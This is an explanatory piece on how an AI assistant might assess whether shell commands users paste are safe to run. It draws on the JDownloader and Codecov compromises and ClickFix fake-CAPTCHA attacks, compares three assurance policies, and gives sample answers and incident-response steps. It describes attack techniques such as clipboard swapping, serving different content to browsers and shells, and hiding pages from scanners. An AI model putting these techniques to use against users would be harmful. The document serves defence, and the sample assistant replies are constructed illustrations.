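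Even the publisher's real page can link to malware. *Official JDownloader site served malware to Windows and Linux users* (Paganini, 2026) reports that attackers changed download links on the official site of JDownloader, a download manager, on May 6 and 7, 2026. Visitors who chose the altered Windows or Linux installers got malware.

The security blogger dstreefkerk (2026) points out in *The curl* that installation pages often load advertising and analytics code from other companies, and anyone who takes over one of those companies' accounts could rewrite the command. An attacker could also leave the visible command alone and change what the visitor copies. The University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks* shows a fake check for Mac users that does this. Users should therefore paste the copied text into the chat instead of retyping what they see. If the assistant says it is safe, they should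 run that same text, because pressing the page's Copy button again could give them something else.

A match shows that the command is genuine, but not that it is safe to run. dstreefkerk notes that Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that spreads through software packages, runs the real installer for Bun, a JavaScript tool, as one of its steps. The assistant should therefore also check that the user wants the software.

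### Commands that download a script

The text of a command can't show that a downloaded script is safe, because the script's owner, or an attacker, can change the script without changing the command.

This happened to Codecov, a company that measures how much of a program's code its tests cover. Its customers regularly downloaded and ran a script called the Bash Uploader. According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), an attacker found a storage key in one of the company's public software packages and used it to alter the script. The altered script copied data from customers' systems, including settings that often contain passwords and access keys. CISA's *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, dates the first change to January 31, 2021. Codecov discovered it on April 1. During those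 two months, an assistant that recognised the usual command and called it safe would have been wrong.

A customer caught the change by calculating the script's hash, a short code that changes if the file does, and comparing it with the one Codecov had published on GitHub. The published hash was still correct because the script the attacker altered was stored elsewhere. A hash on the same site as the script offers much less protection, since whoever alters one can alter the other. Codecov had always offered a way to check the hash but admits it hadn't documented the process properly.

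An assistant with web access could download the script and read it, but as with PasteSwitch, it may not get the same text as the user. A server can send harmless text to a browser and something else to a shell, as dstreefkerk explains. Some fake CAPTCHA pages also show automated scanners a clean page, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Compromised Websites Serving ClickFix Pages* (2026), so the assistant may find no command there.

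A safer method is to save the script without running it, check it, and then run the saved copy. dstreefkerk recommends checking a digital signature, which only someone with the publisher's secret key can produce. The assistant can also read the saved copy, knowing that the user will run the same text. Even then, the assistant may not be able to say that the script is safe. Homebrew's script, for example, downloads more code, so reading every line of it doesn't reveal everything it installs. The assistant can say "This is Homebrew's real installer", which is useful to someone who already trusts Homebrew.

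### Three policies

A developer could have the assistant never call a command safe, call it safe only under the four conditions, or give a graded estimate of the risk. The table shows how the answers might differ.

| Policy | Answer about `df -h` | Answer about Homebrew's installer |
|---|---|---|
| Never give assurance | "I can't tell you whether this is safe." | "I can't tell you whether this is safe." |
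| Give it under the conditions | "This is safe to run." | "This is Homebrew's real installer, but I haven't seen everything it downloads." |
| Give a graded estimate | "The risk is very low." | "The risk is low if you want Homebrew." |

Never telling users that a command is safe resembles some official advice to the public. ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, recommends teaching people to "never copy, paste, or execute commands from websites or pop-ups". Ohio State University's *Beware of ClickFix* tells people not to paste commands of any type unless they normally do so for work, even when dealing with a legitimate business.

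An assistant with this policy would never wrongly call an attack safe, but its caution would give users no information about the command they pasted. If 5% of commands were malicious, 95% of the cautions would be about harmless ones. *Intrusion Detection*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, warns that people may ignore or disable a system that raises frequent false alarms. Someone who has learned to skip the assistant's usual caution might also skip a warning about a real attack. The developer could reduce this problem by reserving "Don't run this command" for commands with a specific sign of danger.

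Calling a command safe when it meets the conditions gives the user useful information, but it takes more work. The assistant needs a decoding program and a way to read the publisher's documentation, and many people installing ordinary software still won't get a simple answer. The assistant will also sometimes be wrong, and a wrong assurance can do more harm than none. For example, security analysts in Bono's study missed far more attacks after an AI had wrongly cleared the emails.

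A graded estimate is more useful to the user who pasted the installer command, and it can take the source into account. An approach between the two extremes makes sense in principle. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are attackers, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

But the estimate would depend heavily on the share of attacks, which the assistant doesn't know. In the earlier example, increasing the assumed share from 5% to 50% raised the remaining risk from 0.5% to 9%. An exact percentage would hide this guess, and many people would probably read "low risk" as permission. Even at a 0.5% risk, about 500 of every 100,000 people who ran a command would run malware. A company would have to check its estimates against what the commands actually did, and keep checking as attackers moved to new sources.

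The conditional policy seems the best of the three for deciding when to use the word "safe". The assistant can still say in ordinary language how concerned it is about other commands, as long as it gives the reason.

### A harmless encoded command

A user has found a forum answer about checking disk space. It contains a line that decodes the string `ZGYgLWg=` and passes the result to the shell. The assistant decodes the string with a program and gets `df -h`. It also reads the rest of the line, since an attacker could put something harmful outside the encoded part. A good answer might be:

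> This is safe to run. The encoded part decodes to `df -h`, which shows how much space is left on each disk. It doesn't delete or download anything, and it won't free up any space. You can type `df -h` yourself instead of pasting the whole line.

Typing the short version means the user runs only what they can see.

### A command that downloads and runs a script

Another user wants to install a coding tool and has found a guide through an advertisement. The guide's command downloads a script from an address the assistant doesn't recognise and runs it immediately.

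> I can't tell you this is safe, because it downloads a script and runs it immediately, and I haven't seen what the script does. I wouldn't run it yet. I suggest finding the installation page on the software maker's official website, without going through the advertisement. If the web address in the command there differs even slightly from the one in yours, I wouldn't use yours. If the maker offers an ordinary installer, you could use that instead. If the page you copied this from asked you to paste it to prove you're human or to fix an error, it's an attack, and I'd close the page.

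An assistant with web access should find the official page and compare the commands itself, because a beginner could easily miss a changed letter. If the commands match, it can tell the user that this is the maker's current command. A match doesn't rule out tampering with the maker's site, a risk that JDownloader's users faced.

### A command that the assistant can only partly decode

A third user pastes a long command from a video's description, which promises a free version of a paid program. The assistant decodes the first part, which creates a folder. The rest builds its text piece by piece, and the assistant can't recover that text.

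> I recommend not running this. I can read only the beginning, which creates a folder. Someone has disguised the rest, and I couldn't work out what it does. The harmless beginning isn't evidence that the rest is safe. If you need this program, I suggest getting it from the company that makes it.

The assistant shouldn't assume the readable part is representative of the whole command, because the author chose which part to disguise. If the command came from the user's employer, the assistant could suggest asking the author for a readable version, since administrators sometimes encode commands for ordinary reasons.

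### A command that the user has already run

The fourth user followed instructions on a fake CAPTCHA page ten minutes ago and now asks what the command did. The command downloaded and ran a script that is no longer available, so the assistant can't identify the malware. But it has enough evidence to treat this as an attack, and the user needs to act before reading an explanation.

Official bodies broadly agree that people should stop using the computer, protect their accounts and report what happened. Most also advise disconnecting the computer from the internet. Ohio University (2026) adds that people shouldn't approve unexpected login requests, which may come from someone using a stolen password.

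Disconnecting from the internet can stop the malware from sending more data, but the attacker may already have some, including browser sessions. It therefore helps to log out of all devices as well as change passwords, as New Zealand's official guide, Own Your Online's *Remove malware from your device*, recommends. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, is too optimistic when it writes that disconnecting stops scammers from getting into bank and shopping accounts.

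Sources disagree about when to change passwords. The FTC tells people to use a different device, and the University of Florida gives the same advice without asking them to clean the computer first. In *Citizens*, Germany's cyber security agency (BSI) advises people to change their passwords only after a successful clean-up. Waiting makes sense for someone with only one device, because malware could steal the new passwords too. Someone with a clean phone has good reason to start at once, since infostealers work quickly. They should keep the infected computer offline until they have dealt with it. BSI's *Infektion mit Schadprogrammen* (2025) recommends changing the email password first, because people use email to reset their other passwords.

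They also disagree about how to clean the computer:

- The FTC recommends a security scan.
- Britain's Stop! Think Fraud's *What to do if your device is infected* also starts with a scan, and recommends wiping the computer only if the antivirus program can't clean it. It doesn't mention disconnecting.
- BSI's 2025 checklist recommends a scan and then, as a rule, reinstalling the operating system.
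- NCSC Switzerland's *How attackers try to spread malware using fraudulent CAPTCHAs and supposed updates* (2024) recommends reinstalling the whole system once someone has confirmed an infection.
- Own Your Online offers a choice but calls a factory reset the most effective method.

The case for reinstalling is stronger after a ClickFix attack. ASD's ACSC found that Vidar, a common infostealer, deletes its original file and runs mainly in memory, so a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the computer is clean.

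Own Your Online tells people to copy important files to a clean USB stick or hard drive before a reset. Stop! Think Fraud warns against backing up an infected device because the backup could contain the malware. Copying only photos and documents should be less risky than a full backup, since it leaves programs behind. Someone with a backup from before the attack can avoid this risk by using that instead.

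Work computers need different treatment. The University of Florida tells staff to disconnect the computer but not to shut it down or log off. The University of Montana's *Fake "Verification" and CAPTCHA Scams* tells people to disconnect if unfamiliar activity continues or someone seems to have remote control, and not to erase or clean the device unless the university's support staff say so. Neither university explains why, but malware that runs in memory may leave little evidence after a restart.

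Cryptocurrency owners have less time, because a thief can empty a wallet in minutes. The Singapore Police Force's *Advisory On Safeguarding Against Compromise Of Cryptocurrency Assets* (2025) tells them to ask their exchange to freeze the account. If a thief may have the seed phrase, the list of words that can restore a wallet, the owner should immediately move everything to a new wallet created on a clean device.

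Disconnecting the computer may also end the user's conversation with the assistant, so the assistant should put all the urgent steps in one message:

> This was an attack, and it may have stolen your passwords. If you're reading this on the computer where you ran the command, take a photo of this message. Then disconnect that computer from the internet and stop using it. If it belongs to your work or school, call the IT staff now, leave it switched on, and don't try to clean it. On your phone or another computer, change your email password, then your bank password, then the others. Log out of all devices wherever you can, and turn on two-factor authentication. Don't approve any login request that you didn't start. If you own cryptocurrency, contact your exchange immediately. If the computer is your own, keep it offline until you or a technician has reinstalled the system. Report the attack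 to the police or your country's cybercrime service. I can't tell exactly what was installed, because the script is no longer available.

The assistant could ask which country the user is in and then name the right place to report the attack. It shouldn't tell everyone who has already run a command to report an attack or erase their computer. Someone who ran `df -h` only needs to hear that it was harmless, and someone who installed Homebrew from its own site has no reason to do either.
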